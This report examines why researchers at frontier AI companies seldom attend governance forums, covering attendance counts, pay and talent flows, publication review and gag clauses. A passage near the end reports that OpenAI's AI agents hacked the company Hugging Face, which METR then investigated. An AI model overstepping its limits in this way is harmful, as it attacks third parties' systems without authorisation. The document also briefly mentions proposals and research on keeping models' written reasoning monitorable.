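# Why leading AI researchers rarely attend AI governance forums, and how governance bodies might draw them in

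## Who the researchers are and what the forums do

AI governance is the making and enforcing of the laws, technical standards and professional norms under which people build and use artificial intelligence. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on the institutes that governments have set up to test advanced AI, Reich (2025) used digital watermarks to show why the term covers more than legislation. Watermarks are hidden marks that identify machine-made text or images. A parliament can require them in a single sentence, but engineers must then specify what counts as a watermark, because lawmakers lack the knowledge to do so. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, called a law passed without engineers' help "functionally inert".

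Many of the engineers whose knowledge matters most now work at a few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Company researchers are the scientists and engineers who do technical work at these firms, as distinct from the executives, lawyers and policy staff. Most discussion of the rules happens elsewhere, in governance forums, which are meetings or standing bodies where people discuss or draft rules, standards or shared assessments of AI. The governance community consists of the officials, diplomats, academics, think-tank staff and campaigners who regularly work on rules for AI. If they seldom meet company researchers, they may be writing rules based on second-hand knowledge of the systems.

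### Four groups inside a company

At least four groups work inside a frontier AI company, and they differ in what they know and what they are allowed to decide. Outsiders often speak of what "OpenAI thinks" or "Google wants", as if everyone in the company held the same view.

Company researchers run experiments, design training methods and test new models for dangerous abilities before public release. They therefore tend to learn first what works, what failed and what the next system will probably be able to do. But they do not all know the same things. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that access to the best models varies within companies, and that some employees report having little more access than academics. Researchers can usually choose experiments and argue for or against a release, but they seldom decide whether a model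 is released.

Research executives, such as chief scientists and heads of safety teams, rank above them. They see work across projects, allocate computing power and staff, and advise on whether a model is ready. The chief executive normally makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for handling severe risks, an internal advisory group assesses a model's dangers and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated person decides. Chief executives also make the companies' promises to governments. In 2023 the Biden administration wanted companies to let official testers examine new models before release, and according to Reich, it negotiated this with the chief executives.

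Policy and legal staff follow legislation, write the company's submissions and represent it at meetings. They know the law and the politics well, but they get most of their technical facts from the researchers. They can also have power over what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before release.

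The four groups overlap slightly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, led research at OpenAI before co-founding the company, and knows more about training a model than most chief executives would. A company's name on a list of participants doesn't show which of the four groups attended. The UK government's record of a 2023 session on safety testing, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten companies' representatives only as "industry leaders".

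### How frontier research left the universities

Thirty years ago, a government that wanted advice on neural networks would have asked a university. Academics introduced the first artificial neural networks and formalised many of the methods AI systems use to learn. In 2013, in an early sign of the shift to industry, Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto and later a Nobel laureate, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of an academic lab and went to work there with two graduate students.

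Computing power explains much of what followed. According to Transformer, less than a decade ago a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. Public funding never approached this scale. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had been spending on DeepMind alone.

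Pay pulled in the same direction. A team of economists linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and earnings, and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of their work, gives these figures:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
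| Top 1% earnings in industry, in 2015 dollars | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top academic salaries, in 2015 dollars | $301,000 | $392,000 |

Moves from universities to industry sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The economists' sample covers AI researchers at every sort of firm and its employment figures stop at 2019, so it can't be used to estimate how many people work at the frontier today. A count of models gives a better indication. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributed 87 of the notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia and five to collaborations between the two. The list is a hand-picked selection of important models rather than a full count, but the margin is wide enough to leave little doubt that industry builds most of them.

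Jurowetzki and colleagues, in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), traced researchers' careers through their publications and found a growing net flow out of universities, above all from elite institutions to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Established professors were only a small part of this flow. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about fifteen a year (*Measurement in AI Policy*, 2020). The Census-linked data suggest that younger researchers were the main source of the growing movement.

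Governments can still find eminent professors of AI. Yoshua Bengio, among the most prominent, stayed at the University of Montreal and has led successive international scientific assessments. But advisers who work directly on the most advanced systems and draw no salary from the companies that make them have become scarce. Outsiders cannot easily catch up by reading, either. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and took out many more patents. Their employers also disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as size and training time for several of their largest systems.

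This loss matters because governments rely on universities for expertise that they do not employ themselves. A professor can take leave, return to a secure post and give advice with no employer's product at stake. Reich, for example, worked full-time at the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, from April 2024 to January 2025. Stanford paid for him under a law that lets outside organisations fund people to serve as federal employees. Congress had never funded the institute, and Reich counted costing the government nothing among his chief qualifications. But he was a philosopher without technical training, and the institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, on the same day as Reich to provide technical leadership.

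Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to industry, 31.59% to academia and 1.96% to government, according to figures Stanford HAI took from an annual survey of computing departments. Government's share has been below 5% every year since 2010. The shift to industry may have peaked, since the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024 and Stanford HAI attributes all of that growth to graduates entering academia. This would do more to restore the supply of academic advisers than their access to frontier systems.

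### A separate governance community

While research moved into companies, other people began working on rules for AI. They came from several backgrounds and are less unified than the word "community" suggests.

One part of the field grew out of worry about catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago to work on making advanced AI safe, but for years most academics regarded the subject as what one AI professor called "very fringe". Its adherents therefore built their own institutions, with training programmes, online forums in place of journals, and donors drawn largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. One such funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Many people in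 this part of the field work in Berkeley or San Francisco, close to the frontier AI companies, and have friends and former colleagues at them.

Think tanks form a second part, and supply governments with officials. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the White House, where he became one of the main architects of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace runs "track two" dialogues, in which people from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. A third part consists of diplomats and human-rights organisations, many with long experience of arguing over rules for the internet. They meet in Geneva and New York, far from the offices where researchers train models.

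Some people move between AI companies and governance. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI to start a non-profit and then went into government. But someone can spend a career in AI governance without working beside a company researcher, and it is at least as easy for a company researcher never to work with anyone in governance.

### Five kinds of forum

Political summits attract the most attention. Heads of government and ministers meet for a few days and adopt a declaration. The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed on 21–22 May 2024, and the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi took place on 16–21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Switzerland will hold the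 next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027.

None of the declarations is binding. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries (including the United States and China), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The endorsed text consists mostly of voluntary projects of which they "take note". A summit's by-products can matter more than its declaration. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI risks under Bengio, and at Seoul 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers agreed under these commitments to publish how they would measure the dangers of their models. No court can enforce that promise, but anyone can check whether a company has published this information.

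UN dialogues are broader and slower. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people took part. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" the co-chairs observed: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries with computing power and skills and those without, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. A company researcher would have little special authority on most of these.

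Scientific panels assess evidence and leave the decisions to governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report at the Geneva meeting, and its next annual report will inform the 2027 Dialogue in New York. The panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said in an interview published by Global Issues that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). A panel's report isn't binding, but it can settle which facts diplomats argue from. Companies hold much of the evidence about frontier systems.

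Expert conferences have the smallest formal output. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes one, a Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance that brought 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates to the Palais des Nations the day after the UN Dialogue closed. Participants discussed how to carry human-rights priorities into the UN process and launched a project on building human-rights checks into the design of AI products. Such meetings produce reports and working relationships, and any influence they have comes later, through other bodies.

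Standards and code-drafting groups come closest to binding law, and they do the kind of work that Reich had in mind with watermarks. The European Union's AI Act obliges makers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, including model makers. The European Commission published it in July 2025. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show by other means that it meets the Act. Technical standards work similarly. A company can ignore a standard until a law or contract refers to it. After that, the wording that engineers agreed on in a drafting group determines what the company has to do.

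## How often company researchers take part

Public records show that company researchers rarely attend some kinds of governance forum but attend others more often. Organisers publish lists of participants, newspapers name guests, and some conference programmes give every speaker's employer. Most of these records are poor, but they are good enough to show this difference.

### A simple count

The method is to take a published list of the people at a meeting, remove duplicates, and pick out everyone who works for a frontier AI company. Each is then classed as a top executive (which covers chief executives, presidents, chairs and finance chiefs), a research executive, a member of the policy or legal staff, or a researcher. The researchers' share of the whole list indicates how likely an official was to meet one. Their share of the company employees indicates whom the companies send, or whom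 the organisers ask for.

The counts below classify each person by current job, regardless of training. Aidan Gomez, for example, was one of the Google researchers who published the transformer, but he would count as a top executive because he now runs the Canadian company Cohere. Microsoft and Amazon count as frontier AI companies because both train their own large models. This definition is broad, so if anything the counts include too many people from frontier companies.

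The best list for the purpose comes from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* contains 139 names, leaving out the second entries of two ministers who appear twice. About sixty are presidents, ministers or other national officials. Most of the rest work for international organisations, universities and campaign groups. Five work for Microsoft or Google:

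| Name | Post | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Smith | Vice chair and president, Microsoft | Top executive |
| Yossi Matias | Vice president and general manager, Google Research | Research executive |
| Joëlle Barral | Senior director of research and engineering, Google DeepMind | Research executive |
| Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | Policy staff |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Principal research scientist and manager, Microsoft AI for Good Lab | Researcher |

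Company people make up 3.6% of the list, and the only researcher among them, Tadesse, makes up 0.7%. Nobody on the list is identified with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. It is doubtful whether Tadesse should count, because the AI for Good Lab applies AI to social and humanitarian problems and doesn't build frontier models. On a strict definition, the list includes no company researchers. Barral and Tadesse are also listed as members of the UN's scientific panel, which probably explains their presence better than any decision by Google or Microsoft to send technical staff.

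These figures may miss some company researchers. More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, so the featured list covers less than 5% of them, and organisers feature people for their prominence. If one in a hundred of the other attendees was a company researcher, nearly thirty attended without being counted. Even a full list of registrations might not show how many came. The United Nations asked participants to register under government, private sector, academia or "others", so a Google lawyer and a Google engineer would both have come under "private sector".

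The list is better evidence of whom the organisers treated as the industry's public representatives. In its preview of the Dialogue, the Hindustan Times named only three AI executives who would take part: Smith, Matias and the head of responsible AI at Infosys, an Indian technology services company. It left out Tadesse, the one staff scientist from a large model developer.

### Summits and palaces

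Company researchers are harder to count at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, because the British government listed organisations, not people. Its list for the first meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 industry bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The full list, which also covers governments, universities, campaign groups and international bodies, has 120 organisations. The government put attendance at about 150 people, so most organisations can have sent only one. A company with one seat at a meeting with many ministers will usually give it to its chief executive.

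The organisers of the 2023 AI Safety Summit did not plan for many company researchers to attend. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the preparations, expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, chief executives of top AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). A staff scientist from OpenAI fits none of these groups. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) highlighted five industry figures, namely Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

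The Seoul summit was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 industry bodies, again without naming the people they sent. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes the company guests as a "select number of global industry leaders", there to report on the safety promises they had made at Bletchley. In a Reuters story published by BusinessWorld before the meeting, Google DeepMind would not confirm that it was coming, but it appears on the final list. The same story reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who had already left Google, turned down an invitation, citing an injury that made flying difficult.

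The names for the 2025 Paris summit come from news coverage before the event. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ expected talks by Altman and by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and an invitation-only dinner for executives and political leaders. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, also listed Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The 2026 New Delhi declaration names the countries that endorsed it but no individuals, so the method can't be applied to it.

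Government leaders have also met AI companies outside the summit series. President Trump brought company heads to the G7 meeting in France in June 2026. *Amodei, Altman, Hassabis attend G7 meeting with Pres. Trump* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all attended.

King Charles III held a smaller gathering on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, citing a Politico report, reported that about 30 senior industry figures were expected and that no guest list or agenda had been published. A royal official said the king's special contribution was his ability "to convene top level stakeholders". The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) names six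 guests. Three came from frontier AI companies: Hassabis (by then chair of Google DeepMind), Sarah Friar (OpenAI's chief financial officer) and Tino Cuéllar (Anthropic's chief global affairs officer). The others were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, a British minister and an adviser to the Pope.

Company researchers had helped set the agenda for that meeting. Two at Anthropic had recently warned that advances in AI could lead to human extinction, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. According to the Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026), Amodei answered Coxon's warning with an essay on slowing down, which contributed to the debate the king's guests had come to discuss. Neither researcher is among the named guests, but more than twenty of the expected thirty remain unidentified, so company researchers may still have attended.

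The follow-up took place at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when the king presented a set of principles for AI. Executives from six technology companies attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader. Hassabis said at the event that some questions "cannot be left to technologists alone". Judging by the names in the press, technologists below executive rank had little part in the discussion.

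The meetings with named company guests give the following counts:

| Meeting | Top executives | Research executives | Policy staff | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 (announced beforehand) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G7, June 2026 (three companies) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geneva, July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dumfries House, September 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

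That makes 21 appearances, of which 15 were by top executives and one was by a researcher. Only 14 different people made them, and Hassabis alone accounts for four. Except for Geneva, though, the names come from reporters, bloggers or a law firm, and few of them would mention an engineer their readers had never heard of. The table therefore shows reliably that top executives represent the companies in public, but others may have attended without being named.

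Attendance figures also don't show whether absent researchers declined an invitation or never received one. At Bletchley, Seoul and Dumfries House, the hosts asked companies to send leaders, and they did. Researchers may be absent from meetings like these because they are rarely invited, although "rarely attend" suggests that they choose to stay away.

### A meeting full of researchers

Some governance meetings consist mostly of researchers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scholarly society, held its second annual conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, and called the conference the year's most important meeting on AI governance.

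The headcount alone can't refute the premise, because "researcher" could mean a law professor, a doctoral student or an engineer at OpenAI, and Forbes doesn't give the participants' employers. If 5% of them came from frontier AI companies, about 40 company researchers attended, far more than are documented at any summit, but if the share was 0.5%, only four did. Nobody can tell from the headcount which is closer. The conference does show that technical people will travel to talk about governance, so the subject alone doesn't put them off.

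### Talks on military AI

In military AI, the complaint about missing experts goes well beyond company staff. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that defence officials led the early work on rules for autonomous weapons, with little input from scientists. It finds that technical experts are still underrepresented at the UN, in unofficial "track two" dialogues, and at REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI.

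The position paper doesn't count how many researchers attend. Its authors, most of them at Harvard and one at the US Army War College, want more AI researchers in these talks, so they are not neutral. Their better evidence is the wording the talks have produced. Diplomats have argued for years over what counts as an autonomous weapon. One influential proposal covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. Almost no weapon in use or close to it does this, so a treaty based on that definition would leave out the drones and targeting software that armies already have. Critics say the definition in US submissions to the UN is too broad and could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

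Simmons-Edler and colleagues would start from how the software behaves. Under their test, the system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings the typical failures of machine learning, and it must contribute to a decision, or to advice, on using lethal force. For example, a targeting model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may have no warning. People who train models know this problem well. A diplomat who defines autonomy by whether a human presses the button can easily miss it, because that human may be acting on the model's error.

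A bad definition can have causes other than ignorance. A government that wants to keep its weapons may prefer a definition that no existing weapon meets, even when engineers are present. The paper mentions that states fear losing an advantage to rivals. The argument also concerns AI researchers in general, not only those at companies. It supports the view that these talks lack technical knowledge, but university scientists could supply much of that knowledge.

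### Where company researchers do appear

Many company researchers attend NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest annual machine learning conferences. Papers list their authors' employers, and at least one author normally comes to present each accepted paper, so the programme partly shows which employers' researchers attended.

Researchers go to these conferences to present work, hear about results before they are widely known, and meet the few hundred people who work on the same problem. Companies pay for the trip because they recruit there. Everyone in the room can follow a technical argument, and a good one improves the speaker's standing among peers. A ministerial plenary offers none of this. Counting papers understates how many company researchers attend, however, because researchers publish much less after moving to industry, as the Census-linked data showed, and those who come only to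 listen do not appear in the programme.

These conferences are poor evidence about governance, since most of their sessions have nothing to do with rules. The Curve is a better test. This conference in Berkeley, California, brings together people from the AI companies, Washington and the AI safety movement. Its 2025 programme included sessions on the US government's AI policy and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so it counts as a governance forum. Company staff who attended included Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who gave a talk on his own account and argued about it at the party afterwards. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who works on policy, gave the closing talk and listened to many others.

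By the method used above, the three are one researcher, one research executive and one member of the policy staff. Three people are too few to generalize from, and their names come from attendees' recollections. They do show that an interest in machine learning and an interest in rules can bring the same people to the same venue.

The Curve differs from a summit in several ways that probably matter. It is a short trip for anyone working in San Francisco. Some policy sessions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Much of the value came from one-on-one conversations. A speaker from OpenAI could also give personal opinions, but at a summit would have had to represent the company. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most, because The Curve combines them all.

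### What no list records

Technical staff may be more common at a summit's side events. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* announced more than 100 of these around the Paris meeting. A company could easily have sent its chief executive to the Grand Palais and its safety researchers to a workshop across the city, and newspapers would have mentioned only the chief executive. Technical policy workshops are also likely to include more technical staff than plenaries, because they choose participants for their expertise.

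People can also take part without travelling. Before the Geneva Dialogue, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026). Someone could sort these by employer and job, using the same method as for names. The United Nations has also published transcripts of Dialogue sessions, so someone could count the people who spoke. This would measure participation better than a featured list, since a delegate who stays silent in a plenary contributes little to it.

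No organisation appears to publish a regular count of how many company researchers attend AI governance forums. Without one, nobody can tell whether their participation is rising or falling. Organisers could easily collect this information each year by adding a question about job role to the registration form.

The present evidence suggests that leading company researchers rarely attend leaders' summits and royal receptions or appear on the main stage of the UN Dialogue, where top executives and policy staff represent the companies. They are probably also rare at talks on military AI, where university scientists seem to be scarce too. They are not rare at machine-learning conferences or at The Curve, which deals directly with governance. The records don't show how often they attend scholarly meetings, such as the one at UNESCO, or the side events around summits. Absence from the main stage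 is weak evidence of indifference, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a public request to the US government, in 2026.

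## What employers let researchers say in public

Company researchers who want to speak at a governance forum usually have to go through their employer first. Managers can decide who represents the company, check the talk's content, or offer the organisers a different speaker. Companies publish little about this process, but Google's Code of Conduct, press reports and former employees' accounts show the main steps.

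### From invitation to podium

A Google DeepMind scientist invited to explain at a UN session how the company tests models for dangerous abilities must first decide whether to speak for the company or as an individual expert. Under Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, employees should check with their manager and the corporate communications department before accepting any public speaking engagement on the company's behalf. This rule does not cover employees who speak as individual experts, but they must still avoid giving the impression that they speak for Google, and should consult two internal communications policies beforehand. Conference programmes usually print the employer under the speaker's name, so a cautious scientist will probably ask for approval either way.

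The company then has to consider the content. Google's staff may share confidential material with outsiders only when a project needs it and under a non-disclosure agreement. A public session can't meet those conditions, so anything confidential has to come out of the slides. Lawyers would normally look for trade secrets and information that business partners shared in confidence. Communications staff would consider how a sentence might read in a headline, and policy staff would check whether it contradicts what the company has told legislators.

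Researchers who travel face further checks. According to the code, showing American technical data to people from other countries can legally count as an export, wherever it happens, and so can carrying such data abroad on a laptop. Even buying a meal for a government official may need advance approval because of anti-bribery law. None of this prevents a talk about published work, but the checks take time, and the people doing them gain nothing if the talk goes ahead.

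Sending a policy specialist avoids much of the trouble. Brian Fuller, of OpenAI's product policy group, discussed safety and ethics at the company on *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast on AI and law. He said his group sets strategy on safety and integrity and advises the teams that build products. Someone in that job already knows the company's agreed positions and probably knows fewer technical secrets than a researcher. This makes sense for the company, but an official who asks why a particular test failed may get a second-hand answer.

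### Review of papers and posts

Talks usually draw on written work, and company staff may release papers and posts only after an internal publication review. The former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers to Transformer also said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its merit. The process also discouraged new work, because researchers who expected a refusal saw little reason to start a project. If this is right, even a complete list of blocked papers would understate the effect of review. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will become faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

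Those accounts are anonymous, but Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, gave a similar one under his own name when he left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company had become so prominent, and reviewers looked at its work from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic that mattered. He had helped write several versions of the review policy and still thought some limits were reasonable for a company, which makes his complaint more credible than one from someone who objected to any review.

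OpenAI rejects the charge that it suppresses findings. After an economics researcher left in 2025 and accused the company of silencing research, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI suppresses findings, since a company can expand its research and still hold back awkward papers.

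Google DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing research. The Financial Times based its April 2025 report on seven current and former scientists, according to TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

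Protecting inventions from competitors explains only part of what the scientists described. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work showing that its own models performed poorly, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Officials deciding how far to trust a system would want both kinds of work. DeepMind replied, in Berkowitz's summary, that telling researchers early what they can publish saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both points can be true even if the most relevant papers arrive late. Six months is a long delay for a forum discussing frontier models, because companies may have released a new generation by then.

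DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the stricter rules. The data firm Zeki found that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing fits that explanation, but pay or rivals' success could also explain the moves.

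### What the law adds

Even an employer with relaxed publication rules has legal reasons to limit what researchers say. A confidentiality agreement can cover almost anything the employer classes as confidential, whether or not it is valuable. Trade-secret law is narrower. It protects information that is worth money because competitors don't have it, and only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that lets engineers describe a training method freely at conferences may therefore lose its case against a competitor that copies the method, so its lawyers have reason to object to details that the researcher considers harmless.

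Securities law matters because some listeners could trade on what they hear. The *Code of Conduct* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, bars employees from using non-public information to trade shares or bet on prediction markets, and from sharing tips so that friends or relatives can trade. If a researcher told a closed workshop when the next model would be ready, listeners could trade on that information even under the Chatham House rule. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly considering stock-market listings in early 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Companies preparing a listing usually become more careful about public statements, because US law restricts how they may promote shares before a sale.

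Competition law is especially awkward for governance forums because they bring rivals together. The law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and Google warns staff in its code that some violations can lead to prison. The code also says that sharing prices, costs or market distribution with competitors can be illegal or look improper. Researchers from two companies can normally discuss published results or compare methods for testing a model, but they should not exchange unreleased prices or promise each other to delay a product.

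Some safety proposals come close to such a promise. In August 2026 Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from reading a model's written reasoning. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the proposal. Such an agreement could make AI safer, but it would also commit competitors not to build a certain kind of product. Lawyers might well approve a carefully drafted version, but the researchers couldn't safely agree to one on their own in an informal conversation at a conference.

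*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' public request, avoids most of this difficulty by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. American courts generally exempt joint requests to the government from competition law. One signatory, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved, which would need much closer legal attention. Joint scientific work raises fewer legal concerns. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

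### Promises never to criticise

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. OpenAI used one for departing employees until 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document, reported that it banned former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper reported that this was likely worth millions of dollars.

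Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity when he left OpenAI in April 2024 so that he could stay free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Few people could be expected to do the same. On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that the departure agreement's threat to vested equity had "embarrassed" him and that the company would change the agreement, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. Within a week OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise had been mutual. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 called for all advanced AI companies to stop enforcing such terms.

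The change at OpenAI did not affect other employers' contracts. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just left Google DeepMind in Britain, published a clause from a 2024 confidentiality agreement that "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, described the same lifelong ban to the BBC. Dozens of current staff protested in an internal discussion, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

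Google quickly relaxed the ban but did not end it. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson announced that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. Existing contracts did not change, and new employees still may not disparage the company while they work there. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a legally protected report of wrongdoing or danger. But someone at a governance forum is more likely to criticise a weak test or a bad policy than to report a crime, so that protection would often not apply. One employee doubted that a court would enforce the ban but thought it could still intimidate people.

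These clauses matter for governance because former employees are an obvious alternative when a company will not send its researchers. They know how the work was done and no longer need a manager's approval to travel. A lifelong ban on criticism makes them much less useful to forum organisers, even if Google never takes anyone to court.

### Contact with outside experts

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed centred on contact with outside experts. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for that investigation.

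OpenAI's security staff later suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher working on the investigation for METR. According to the Hindustan Times, they asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni had permission to discuss the proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and reported removing company secrets before sharing it. The reason Wang was given, however, concerned access to an executive's email. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

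In a statement printed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak replied that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

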